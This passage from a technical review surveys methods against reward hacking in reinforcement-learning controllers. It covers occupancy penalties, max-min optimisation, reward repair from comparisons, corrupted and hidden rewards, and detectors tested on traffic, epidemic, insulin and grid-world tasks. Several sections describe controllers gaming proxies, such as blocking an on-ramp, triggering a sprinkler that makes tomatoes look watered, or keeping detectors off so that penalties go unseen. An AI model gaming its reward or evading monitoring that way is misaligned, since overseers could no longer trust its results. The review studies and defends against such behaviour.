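| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With the best occupancy penalty, controllers outperformed the reference policy in all four simulators instead of severely hacking the proxy reward. Action penalties prevented most of the harm, but they did not really improve performance in the epidemic and insulin simulators.

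In the traffic and insulin tasks, the occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, it achieved only 21%. One likely reason is that the proxy contains no information about political cost. Another is that a much better policy may look very different from all the lockdown strategies that the reference policy imitates, in which case penalising departures from the reference policy would prevent most of the available improvement.

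In the tomato grid, the penalised controller did better than one trained on the true reward. Training on the true reward must therefore have failed to find the best policy, so the last column isn't a strict upper limit.

### Planning for the worst true reward

ORPO's bound is pessimistic, but it could be tighter. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng assume the true reward could be any function with a fixed mean and standard deviation that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. They then train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions is worst for it, which is called max-min optimisation.

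They solve for the worst case exactly. On the standard scale, the policy's true gain is at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

Any true reward in the set is $r$ times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The first term is the gain from the proxy's share, and the second is the largest possible loss from the remainder. The second term contains $\chi^2-g^2$ instead of $\chi^2$ because part of the change in behaviour raised the proxy, and that part cannot lower the remainder.

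In the worked example, the max-min bound raises the guaranteed gain at a divergence of 4 from ORPO's 0.67 to 1.2 standard deviations. At a divergence of 9, the increase is only from −0.67 to −0.59. For any policy that raises the proxy, both bounds are positive under the same condition, $g^2>(1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the max-min bound cannot certify any policy that ORPO's bound fails to certify. It guarantees a larger gain for the policies that pass, and training on it may produce a different policy.

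The worst reward in the set may be absurd, such as one that punishes a harmless combination of speeds. A linear version avoids this by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with unknown but non-negative weights. This narrows the set, and the designer can also read from the worst-case weights which features the policy is most vulnerable on.

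Liu, Sun and Zheng compared the general max-min version with ORPO in five environments, including the four in the table above. They left the linear version out of the insulin task and a language-model task because the rewards in those tasks rest on a single feature. They found that ORPO's policies still visited some situations that the reference policy rarely or never visits, because the discriminator was trained too little in each round. Training it for longer greatly reduced these visits and made ORPO's policies more robust. Some of the advantage over the original ORPO therefore comes from a better discriminator rather than the max-min objective.

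The general max-min policy had the highest worst-case return, and the linear version came second. The linear version did best when the worst case was restricted to linear rewards. When the worst case could also use features missing from the proxy, the linear version did worse, while the general version's result barely changed. This matters in tasks like the epidemic one, whose proxy omits political cost.

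Liu, Sun and Zheng also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and epidemic tasks. The general max-min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This is better evidence than the worst-case scores, which the method was trained to maximise. On the simulators' actual true rewards, they describe their policies only as competitive with the alternatives. The method seems to protect against a wider range of possible objectives without clearly improving results on any particular one.

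### When no penalty weight works

A penalty for departing from the reference policy applies to good departures as well as bad ones. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained three policies in each of four grid worlds: a safe policy in a version without the loophole, a hacking policy on the faulty reward and a good policy on the true reward. They then looked for a penalty weight that would rank the good policy above the other two.

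The weight on the divergence penalty must be small enough for the good policy to beat the safe one, and large enough for the good policy to beat the hacking one. In an invented example, the safe, good and hacking policies earn proxy returns of 10, 14 and 40. The good policy has a divergence of 2 from the safe one, and the hacking policy has a divergence of 4. The good policy then beats the safe one only if the weight is below $(14-10)/2=2$, and beats the hacking one only if the weight is above $(40-14)/(4-2)=13$, so no weight meets both conditions. With the other numbers unchanged, a suitable weight would exist only if the hacking policy's divergence exceeded 15.

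The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The result depends on how random the policies are, so Opryshko and colleagues tested two kinds. One chooses each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. The other acts at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

| Test world | Chi-squared, graded choice | Chi-squared, 5% random | KL, graded choice | KL, 5% random |
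|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box moving | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Absent supervisor | 100% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Tomato watering | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Rocks and diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 cases, no run had a suitable weight. Even in cases where all the runs had one, the same weight might not have worked for every run.

Differences between the reference policies may explain why this result differs from ORPO's success in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato grid. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time, so a better policy was close by. Opryshko and colleagues' safe policy came from a different version of the world, and the good policy was further away. The hacks also earned very high proxy rewards. In the world with rocks and diamonds, a diamond earns 1 point and a rock normally loses 1, but flipping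 a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10.

The test is limited because it ranks only three fixed policies. Opryshko and colleagues didn't run ORPO itself, which might have settled on a fourth policy that was better than the safe one but not the best, as happened in the epidemic simulator.

### Screening what the controller learns from

Opryshko and colleagues' alternative, modification-considering value learning, screens each new experience before the controller learns from it, rather than using a reference policy. An experience is one step, consisting of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state.

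The controller first trains on data without any reward hacking and learns to predict rewards from it. When a later reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the method makes two copies of the controller. One trains for a while on the old data alone, and the other on the old data plus the new experience. The method runs both policies in simulation and scores them with the controller's current estimates of reward. It discards the new experience if learning from it leads to a lower score.

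In the box-moving world, the robot should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points. To collect these points repeatedly, the robot has to push the box down. When the method first encounters the 5 points, it predicts that learning from them would lead to less upward pushing, which is worse by its current estimates, so it rejects them. In a variant where collecting the points doesn't interfere with the box, the method learns from them.

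The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as normal in the robot tasks. If the estimated return is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience can reduce the forecast policy's true return by at most $2\varepsilon$. But an operator who can't observe the true return has no way to determine $\varepsilon$.

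Much of the success seems to come from the clean starting data. Without it, the method did no better than an ordinary controller. A simpler version that had the clean data, but froze the reward predictions and skipped the screening, was enough in five of the seven tasks. The scoring step also used the simulator's true dynamics, except in one box-moving test. In the tomato world, the method worked only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet, and an operator with such a model could have written a better proxy.

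The method would probably not have prevented the on-ramp failure. Most of the faulty rewards in these tests are surprising, such as a hidden button worth 50 points, whereas a controller that blocks the ramp earns an ordinary reward for high average speed. A model trained on normal driving could predict that reward quite well, so it would not trigger a check, and the higher speed would pass a check anyway. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the controller's own estimates already assign high value to the wrong thing.

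### Choosing the weight without seeing the true reward

An operator using ORPO has to choose $\lambda$. The standard deviation of the proxy is easy to calculate from logs, but $r$ is its correlation with the true reward, which the operator rarely or never observes.

Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem by trying a range of weights and reporting the one with the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that this is infeasible when the true reward is unknown. An operator should therefore not expect to match the results in the table of best penalties, which show what the method can achieve with a well-chosen weight. The next table shows the results for the other weights, using the chi-squared penalty on states and actions together.

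| Weight as a multiple of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ | Correlation for which theory recommends it | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 |
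| 1 | 0 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 |
| Reference policy | | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |

The best weight for the epidemic simulator, 0.02, gives disastrous results in the traffic simulator and bad ones in the insulin simulator. In traffic, cutting the weight to a quarter of its best value brings back reward hacking. The operator can't detect this from the training reward, because the proxy reward is very high when the controller blocks the ramp.

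In practice, a heavy penalty does not guarantee a policy as good as the reference policy. At a weight of 1, no policy can score higher than the reference policy, so exact optimisation would return it. In the insulin simulator, however, the practical algorithm scored −113.3 at that weight, clearly worse than the reference policy's −72.6. Errors in the discriminator may be responsible, because the penalty depends exponentially on its output.

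In the same table, a weight of 0.2 did at least as well as the reference policy in all three simulators, and it was also the best weight in the tomato grid. It might make a reasonable default. However, one can identify it only in hindsight, using true rewards from four simulators, and it matches the theory's recommendation only for a correlation of 0.98.

The max-min method also needs a value for $r$. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies with several values and kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case return, which can be calculated without the true reward. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for insulin. These values are not estimates of the real correlations. For a policy that raises the proxy, assuming a higher $r$ always improves the calculated worst case, so a good worst-case score can't confirm that the assumed correlation is right. Liu, Sun and Zheng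 say there is no principled way to select $r$ yet.

An operator with some measurements of the true reward could estimate $r$ while running the reference policy, without the risk of trying a new one. The estimate doesn't have to be precise. If 50 independent pairs of measurements show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.39 to 0.75, and the recommended weight lies between 0.92 and 0.66 times $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. But the definition requires a true reward for each state and action, and many true objectives, such as journey times and deaths, aren't defined that way. For the political harm done by a lockdown, the operator would have to guess $r$, and the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of that guess.

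## Ways to use scarce measurements of the true objective

A penalty for deviating from the reference policy limits the damage a bad proxy can do, but choosing the penalty's weight well requires some knowledge of the true reward. Operators who can occasionally measure the true objective, or ask people to judge outcomes, can also use that information to correct the proxy. How well this works depends on what they can assume about the errors in the signals they already have.

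### When the observed reward may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a controller that observes a reward $\tilde R(s)$ in each state $s$, while the true reward is $R(s)$. Both lie between 0 and 1. They may differ because the proxy is poorly written, a sensor is faulty, or the controller has found a way to tamper with the signal. If nothing limits the errors, no controller can do well in every case.

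The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where the true reward is $1-R(s)$ and the errors make the controller observe exactly the same rewards as in the original. A hypothetical choice between two signal plans illustrates the consequence.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| True reward if the signal is right | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0.1 | 0.8 |

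A controller that always picks plan A loses nothing in the first world and 0.7 per decision in the mirror world, and one that always picks plan B does the reverse. Picking each plan half the time minimises the worst-case loss, with an average loss of 0.35 per decision in either world. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that any policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Collecting more proxy data doesn't help, because both worlds produce the same data.

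Limiting the number of errors is not enough either. In some problems with 100 states, at most two of them wrongly scored, a controller can end up losing 0.99 of a possible 1 per step. This can happen even if the controller knows the limit, can move freely between states and uses Bayesian reasoning to allow for errors. It observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes ever contradicts an inflated reward.

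The solution is to learn about a state from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose at most $q$ states give wrong information. A controller can then learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be reliable or from more than $2q$ different states, where a majority vote gives the right answer. With one unreliable state, observing from three states is enough. Their upper bound on the average learning time is about 20 trillion steps for 100 states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states, but that bound is for a controller that explores at random.

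In an epidemic, a random survey can serve as the reliable state because its estimate of infections does not depend on the testing rules. Voting among several sources fails if they share the same error, as speed detectors on the same highway would.

### Paying to observe the reward

Reliable measurements usually cost money, so an operator has to decide how many to buy. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) analyses a controller that observes its reward only when it pays a fixed cost $c$.

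In the simplest version, the controller makes $n$ decisions among the same few options, and each observation reduces its total reward by $c$. If the average rewards of two options differ by $\Delta$, the controller needs roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell them apart, which reduces its reward by $c/\Delta^2$. If it doesn't tell them apart, it risks losing $\Delta$ on every decision, or $n\Delta$ in total. The hardest case is when these two losses are equal, at $\Delta=(c/n)^{1/3}$, and the loss there grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$. If observations don't reduce the reward, the controller loses only $\Delta$ each time it tries the worse option, and the same argument gives a loss proportional to $n^{1/2}$. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, the loss is about 10,000 when observations reduce the reward and 1,000 when they don't.

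The best plan is to pay for observations at the start and then stop for good, because information is worth less when fewer decisions remain, but it is harder to know when to stop. Suppose a road authority currently prefers plan A to plan B, and a journey-time survey costs 3 units. One more survey could not reverse the preference, but five in a row could. If the authority considered only the next survey, it would see no value in it and stop. Under Krueger and colleagues' rule, it instead compares the cost of all five surveys, 15 units, with the expected loss from committing to plan A now. If that loss is 20 units, it should keep measuring. In their experiments, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust to changes in observation cost.

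The operator should also measure where the result could change a decision. If all traffic passes through the same tunnel and no signal plan affects the delay there, measuring that delay won't help to choose a plan. The money is better spent measuring delay on the ramp or the side road, where the plans differ. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes an opposite case, in which the paths fork at the start and every later reward affects the first choice, so the controller should observe the reward everywhere.

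Greece's Eva system gathered information in this way when it tested travellers from countries with few recent results. But Krueger and colleagues assume that a reward is visible immediately and only for the current action. This is roughly true of a road survey, but not of a count of deaths that becomes final four weeks later.

### Rewards hidden some of the time

Sometimes a measurement cannot be bought, because the inspector is elsewhere or the sensor's battery is flat. In 2024 Parisi and colleagues introduced monitored Markov decision processes to describe such cases. These extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, by adding a monitor. The monitor has its own state and penalties, and determines at each step whether the controller sees its reward or a blank. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a button switches monitoring on, after which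 the controller sees its rewards but is penalised for the monitoring.

A missing reward is different from a reward of zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The controller no longer sees rewards, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. If a traffic controller loses 5 points for each hour of congestion and the software records missing rewards as zeros, a congested hour with the detectors off will look 5 points better than it was. A controller that could influence the detectors would learn to keep them off.

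Hidden rewards also differ from sparse ones, such as a fuel figure that arrives once at the end of a run. The controller receives a correct value of zero at the other steps when a reward is sparse, but receives no value for a step whose reward is hidden.

Many learning methods explore by trying any action that might still be the best. They may never press the monitoring button, because pressing it is already known to bring a penalty and no reward. But without pressing it, they can't learn what the other actions are worth.

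*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a problem as hopeless if its reward can never be observed, because no amount of exploration will reveal it. *Model-Based Exploration* responds by having the agent assume the worst about any outcome that stays hidden after enough attempts to observe it, and avoid that outcome. This makes sense if the outcomes of other options can be observed. For instance, a road authority could refuse to divert traffic onto streets without sensors. But the method can't help a government choose between stages of lockdown by the political damage they do, because that damage is hidden at every stage and the worst case is equally bad for all of them.

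A controller could also predict unobserved rewards from rewards observed in similar situations. A reward model that does this can be used more widely than one that needs an observation for every combination of state and action. However, situations where the reward is unobserved may differ from the others in ways that affect the reward, as a highway with a blocked ramp differs from one in normal use.

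Rewards may also be visible in training but hidden after deployment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) shows that hiding them can change the best policy. Suppose a controller is meant to limit the delay in whichever of two districts is worse off. A random event has already delayed one of them by ten minutes, and the controller must add either ten minutes to one district or four minutes to each. If it can observe which district was delayed, it should add ten minutes to the other, so that neither has more than ten. If it can't, adding ten minutes to one district will bring that district's delay to 20 minutes half the time, and the worse-off district's delay will average 15 minutes. Adding four minutes to each is then better, because the worse-off district has 14. A controller trained with the delays visible would learn to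 add ten minutes to the district that wasn't delayed, a rule it could not follow after deployment.

### Correcting an estimate with laboratory samples

In inferential control, process engineers use a soft sensor to estimate product quality from temperatures and flows, adjust the process to keep the estimate on target, and correct the estimate when a laboratory result arrives.

For example, a distillation column should deliver a product with 2.0% impurity. According to the engineers' model, each extra degree at a certain point in the column lowers impurity by 0.1 percentage points. The laboratory takes a sample every eight hours and reports two hours later. At 10:00 it reports 2.6% for the 08:00 sample, when the estimate was 2.0%. A common way to correct the estimate is to add a term $b$ and update it by

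$$b_{\text{new}}=b_{\text{old}}+K\,\bigl[y_{\text{lab}}(t)-\hat y(t)\bigr]$$

where $t$ is the time of the sample, $y_{\text{lab}}$ is the laboratory result and $\hat y$ is the estimate. The factor $K$ is below 1 because a single laboratory result can itself be off. With $K=0.5$, the correction is 0.3 points, which raises the current estimate from 2.0% to 2.3%. The controller responds by raising the temperature by 3 degrees, and the true impurity falls to 2.3%. Each later sample halves the remaining error again.

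Engineers must compare the laboratory result with the estimate for 08:00, when they took the sample. If the estimate had risen to 2.5% by 10:00, comparing the result with that later figure would have given an error of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.6.

The method fails if the relationship between temperature and impurity reverses, for example if a change in the raw material makes each extra degree raise impurity by 0.1 points.

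| | Impurity if heat lowers it, as the model assumes | Impurity if heat raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 2.60% | 2.60% |
| After the first | 2.30% | 2.90% |
| After the second | 2.15% | 3.35% |
| After the third | 2.08% | 4.03% |

The correction changes the level of the estimate but not the direction of the controller's adjustments, so the controller responds to each accurate laboratory result by making the product worse. The next result exposes the problem, because impurity has risen when it should have fallen. Without a laboratory, an operator would see only that the estimate was on target.

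A health ministry could correct case counts the same way, multiplying them by the number of infections per positive test in the latest survey week. But a change in the testing rules would make that multiplier wrong.

### Fixed targets that keep losses small

Engineers can also rely less on rare measurements by choosing carefully what to control. Skogestad (2000), in *Self-optimizing control*, recommends controlling variables that keep operation nearly optimal when they are held constant. Central banks similarly adjust interest rates to hold inflation steady for the sake of the wider economy.

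An industrial dryer has a heat setting $u$ and dries feed with unmeasured moisture $d$. Too little heat leaves the product damp and too much wastes fuel, so the loss is $(u-d)^2$. The engineers expect $d=5$ and could fix the heat at 5, but if the moisture then rises to 7, the loss is 4. Alternatively, they could hold the outlet temperature constant. On a suitable scale it equals $u-0.8d$, since wetter feed cools the outlet, and its ideal value at the expected moisture is 1. When the moisture rises to 7, keeping the outlet at 1 raises the heat to 6.6, and the loss is only 0.16, without anyone measuring the moisture or the loss. This method still needs an accurate sensor, because a reading that is 0.5 too high would reduce the heat to 6.1 and increase the loss to 0.81.

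Real processes are rarely this linear, so large disturbances can shift the best target. *Combining Self-Optimizing Control and Extremum-Seeking Control* (2017) considers this problem in an ammonia reactor. Extremum-seeking control makes small changes to a setting and continues in whichever direction improves the measured objective. Engineers can use it to adjust the targets slowly while the ordinary controller handles fast disturbances, if they can measure the objective at least some of the time.

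Holding a proxy at a fixed value removes the incentive to push it to extremes. In the invented on-ramp example, a controller told to hold average speed at 20 m/s, the average when the car merges, would gain nothing by blocking the ramp. But choosing the right target requires knowledge of the true objective. In NICE-SUGAR, patients whose clinicians aimed for a fixed range of blood glucose died more often than those with a looser target.

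### A written reward as evidence of intent

When a designer can't measure the true objective at all, the reward that the designer wrote still contains information about it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the controller treats this reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. The inputs are the written proxy, the situation the designer had in mind and a set of possible true rewards. A standard way to formalise the inference is

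$$P(\tilde R\mid R)\;\propto\;\exp\bigl(\beta\,J(\tilde\pi,R)\bigr)$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that optimises the proxy in the situation the designer had in mind, and $\beta$ describes how reliably the designer picks good proxies. A designer is therefore more likely to write a proxy that produces good behaviour there. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

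Suppose a designer writes a reward for average speed while thinking of a highway without ramps. Fast traffic and short journeys go together there, so the reward fits both objectives equally well. On a highway with a ramp, holding a car there can keep traffic fast but lengthen journeys. The controller can detect this conflict and avoid actions whose value is uncertain, so it lets the car merge. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this method reduced reward hacking in the original experiments. The survey also describes a version in which the controller asks the user about the situations where it is most uncertain.

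The inference depends on the proxy having worked well in the situation the designer wrote it for, an assumption that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit. If the designer had written the speed reward for a highway with a ramp, the method would assume that the resulting behaviour was good and treat the blocked ramp as evidence that the designer approved of blocking it.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes reward design easier by letting the designer write a separate proxy for each of several environments. A designer could write one reward for open highways and another for ramps, without finding a single formula that suits both. The method then combines the proxies as independent evidence about one true reward, but they are not independent if the designer overlooks the same harm in every environment.

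### Repairing a reward by comparing recordings

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that inverse reward design does not suit their traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks, because the written rewards there produce very bad behaviour. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, instead uses comparisons between recordings of whole runs to learn a correction $g$:

$$\hat R=\tilde R+g$$

In each comparison, a judge sees one recording from a controller trained on the current version of the reward and one from the reference policy, and says which is better. A neural network then learns $g$ from all the comparisons so far, a new controller trains on the repaired reward, and the process repeats.

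The repaired reward should predict the judge's choices. In the usual model of such choices, the probability that the judge prefers recording A to recording B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)]}}$$

where $\hat R(A)$ is the total discounted reward over recording A. Suppose the proxy gives 22.9 to a recording with a blocked ramp and 20 to one of ordinary driving. It then predicts a 95% chance that the judge prefers the blocked ramp. The judge actually prefers ordinary driving. For the repaired reward to predict that choice with 90% probability, the gap between the recordings has to change by 5.1 points.

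Training could raise the score of ordinary driving or lower that of the blocked ramp. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer it towards lowering the bad score, with two penalties added to the prediction error $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy ranked the pair correctly}}{\operatorname{mean}}\bigl[g(A)^2+g(B)^2\bigr]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy ranked the pair wrongly}}{\operatorname{mean}}\bigl[g(\text{preferred})^2\bigr]$$

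The first penalty discourages changes where the proxy already agrees with the judge. The second discourages raising the score of the recording that the judge preferred. The weights on both penalties shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so a proxy that is wrong in other ways can still be repaired. In the tomato-watering grid world, training without these penalties gave too much reward to whatever the reference policy did, so the controller began to copy that policy and never explored the tomatoes it leaves dry.

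Comparing each new controller with the reference policy is just as important. A rival repair method compares only recordings of its own controller, choosing the pairs on which its reward models disagree most. In the tomato world, the controller headed in every recording for the sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The judge preferred recordings in which the controller passed more tomatoes on the way, so the method learned to reward passing those few tomatoes, and the controller never tried the rest.

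Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a similar scheme, in which a person revises the proxy at intervals. That person must know the whole state and which quantities to include, while the judge here only has to say which of two recordings is better.

### How many comparisons it took

In each round, the experimenters recorded the same number of runs from both policies and compared every possible pair.

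| Task | Length of one recording | Recordings per policy | Comparisons per round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 300 steps | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Insulin | a third of a 20-day run | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Epidemic | 192 days | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much higher true reward in the insulin and epidemic tasks than any alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. In traffic, learning from scratch did equally well. Given more comparisons, other methods sometimes caught up, but none did better than reward repair in any task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues increased the number of independent runs to nine, reward repair's advantage over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round for the insulin and epidemic tasks, but not for traffic.

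Learning from scratch was also erratic, with controllers getting better and then worse as comparisons accumulated. In the tomato world, after 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward was high whenever the robot stood on a square with a tomato, so it circled on one square instead of watering the others. An operator who couldn't see the true reward could not tell whether the latest controller was a good one.

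The counts in the table don't show how few comparisons would be enough, because the experimenters fixed the size of each round in advance, partly to limit the computation needed to train so many controllers. At a minute per comparison, a person would need about 208 hours for two rounds in the epidemic task. Those comparisons involve only 316 recordings, though, so a judge who could rate each recording consistently would need much less time.

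Reward repair also beat ORPO-style training, even though the experimenters used the true reward to choose the best penalty for ORPO. The reference policies were fairly weak, so staying close to them was less useful. Reward repair worked almost as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with a sensible one, because the policy's recordings only have to provide a contrast. But the written proxy has to be informative. When reward repair started from a random reward function, it failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato world.

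A theorem in the same paper shows that the controller is at least as good as the reference policy if it has stopped changing from one round to the next, the judge makes no mistakes and the repaired reward agrees with every comparison. If the controller's recordings were worse, the judge would have ranked them lower, and the repaired reward would have led to a different controller. The theorem assumes that the judge ranks recordings by how far their decisions fall short of the best possible ones. The controller may still stop improving too early, because once it beats the reference policy and the proxy also ranks it higher, the comparisons give little reason to look for a better one.

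Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the correction network's size and training settings using comparisons that included recordings from a controller trained on the true reward. They tuned the networks that learn from scratch in the same way, so the two are evaluated fairly, but an operator without access to the true reward would have to choose the settings some other way.

### Can people recognise the true objective in a recording?

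A program, not a person, judged each pair of recordings, choosing between them with probabilities that depended on their true rewards, so the experiments assume that judges can recognise the true objective. In the tomato world, doubling the noise in the judgements made the results worse. It lowered the chance of judging a pair correctly from, for example, 90% to 75%. This noise was random, whereas a judge who overlooks the same harm in every recording makes a consistent error, which more comparisons would only reinforce.

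The assumption is reasonable in the traffic task because a car that stays stopped on the ramp for the whole recording is easy to see, and few people would prefer that recording.

Harm that develops slowly is harder to judge, and the simulated judge in the insulin task was unlikely to detect it. The program discounted rewards by 1% for each five-minute step. If the rewards are of similar size throughout a recording that lasts nearly a week, the first day accounts for about 94% of the discounted total, and everything after the second day for 0.3%. Yet the known failure in this task is a small shortfall of insulin that builds up over many doses.

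Real doctors would have to wait years for the outcomes. In ACCORD, 5.0% of patients died under tight glucose control and 4.0% under standard control. If doctors compared the complete records of one random patient from each group, both patients would have survived or both would have died in about 91% of pairs. The doctors would have to decide those pairs on other grounds, and if they used glucose readings, they would favour the treatment that killed more people. In the remaining pairs, the patient who died would be the one under tight control only 56% of the time. Asking more doctors to judge the same records would not change these percentages.

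Small effects spread over many people cause a similar problem. Ramp metering in the Twin Cities saved about one second per driver, which nobody could notice in a recording of a single trip. A judge could compare totals for the whole region, but only if someone had measured them. A recording that shows only the highway would also leave out any traffic pushed onto local streets.

People's judgements may be the best available measure of the political cost of a lockdown, since that cost depends on what people think. A government could show a representative sample of residents two simulated epidemics, with the infections and restrictions in each, and ask which they would rather live through. Their answers would give some evidence of how they weigh restrictions against infections. They would be weaker evidence about whether an early lockdown would cause unrest, because people reading about a lockdown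 may react differently from people living under one.

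## Detecting a failing proxy without seeing the true objective

Correcting a proxy requires either measurements or judges who can recognise a bad outcome. An operator with neither might settle for a detector that flags when a controller starts to behave suspiciously. Pan and colleagues built Polynomaly, a benchmark for such detectors, using the controllers from their 2022 experiments.

### Comparing an unknown controller with a trusted one

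Polynomaly has five tasks, four in traffic and one in the epidemic simulator. Each comes with a trusted reference policy and a set of policies trained with networks of different sizes. One of the researchers labelled these policies acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, and left out the ambiguous ones. A detector has to tell the two groups apart without access to the true reward.

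The detectors that Pan and colleagues tried run the unknown policy in the simulator and check it at intervals, every ten steps in traffic and every day in the epidemic. At each check they calculate how differently the trusted policy would act in the same situation. One of their two distance measures, the Hellinger distance, is

$$D(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

where $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the two policies' probabilities of choosing action $a$. It is 0 if the policies act identically and 1 if they have no action in common. (The other measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence.) The detector then reduces all the distances from a run to one score, either their mean or their range.

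The choice between mean and range can reverse the ranking. Suppose one policy matches the trusted policy on 190 days of a 200-day epidemic and does something completely different on the other ten. Its mean distance is 0.05 and its range is 1. A second policy that differs by 0.1 every day has a mean of 0.1 and a range of 0, so it ranks as more suspicious by mean but less suspicious by range.

The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

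| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| On-ramp, speed counts only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| On-ramp, speed replaces journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost missing | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

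Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. On the epidemic task, one detector did slightly worse than guessing while another did very well, perhaps because tightening restrictions early is a sharp departure that lasts only a few days. An operator would have to pick the detector that suits the fault before knowing what the fault is.

There are also very few policies. In the first task, seven problematic and three acceptable policies make 21 pairs, and an AUROC of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly. A random ranking of the ten policies would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

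Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of problems caught), at the alarm threshold that gives the best score. In the first task, all three detectors score 0.824, the same as flagging all ten policies would.

### Unusual behaviour is not always harmful

These detectors measure how far a policy departs from the trusted one, but a better policy also has to depart from it. A controller that found a smoother way to merge could therefore set off the same alarm as one that blocked the ramp.

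Harm can also occur without any single unusual action. In the insulin example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a detector that compares actions would give a low score while the patient's glucose drifted out of the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures would catch the drift, but it would also flag a controller that kept glucose steadier than the trusted policy did. Such an alarm is a good reason to inspect a recording or take a measurement, but not to shut the controller down permanently.

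### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors and tested them on games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Experts labelled 2,156 training episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The combined detector caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct.

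By these figures, the detector raised a false alarm in about 6% of clean episodes. If 2% of episodes involved hacking and its error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in five would be correct.

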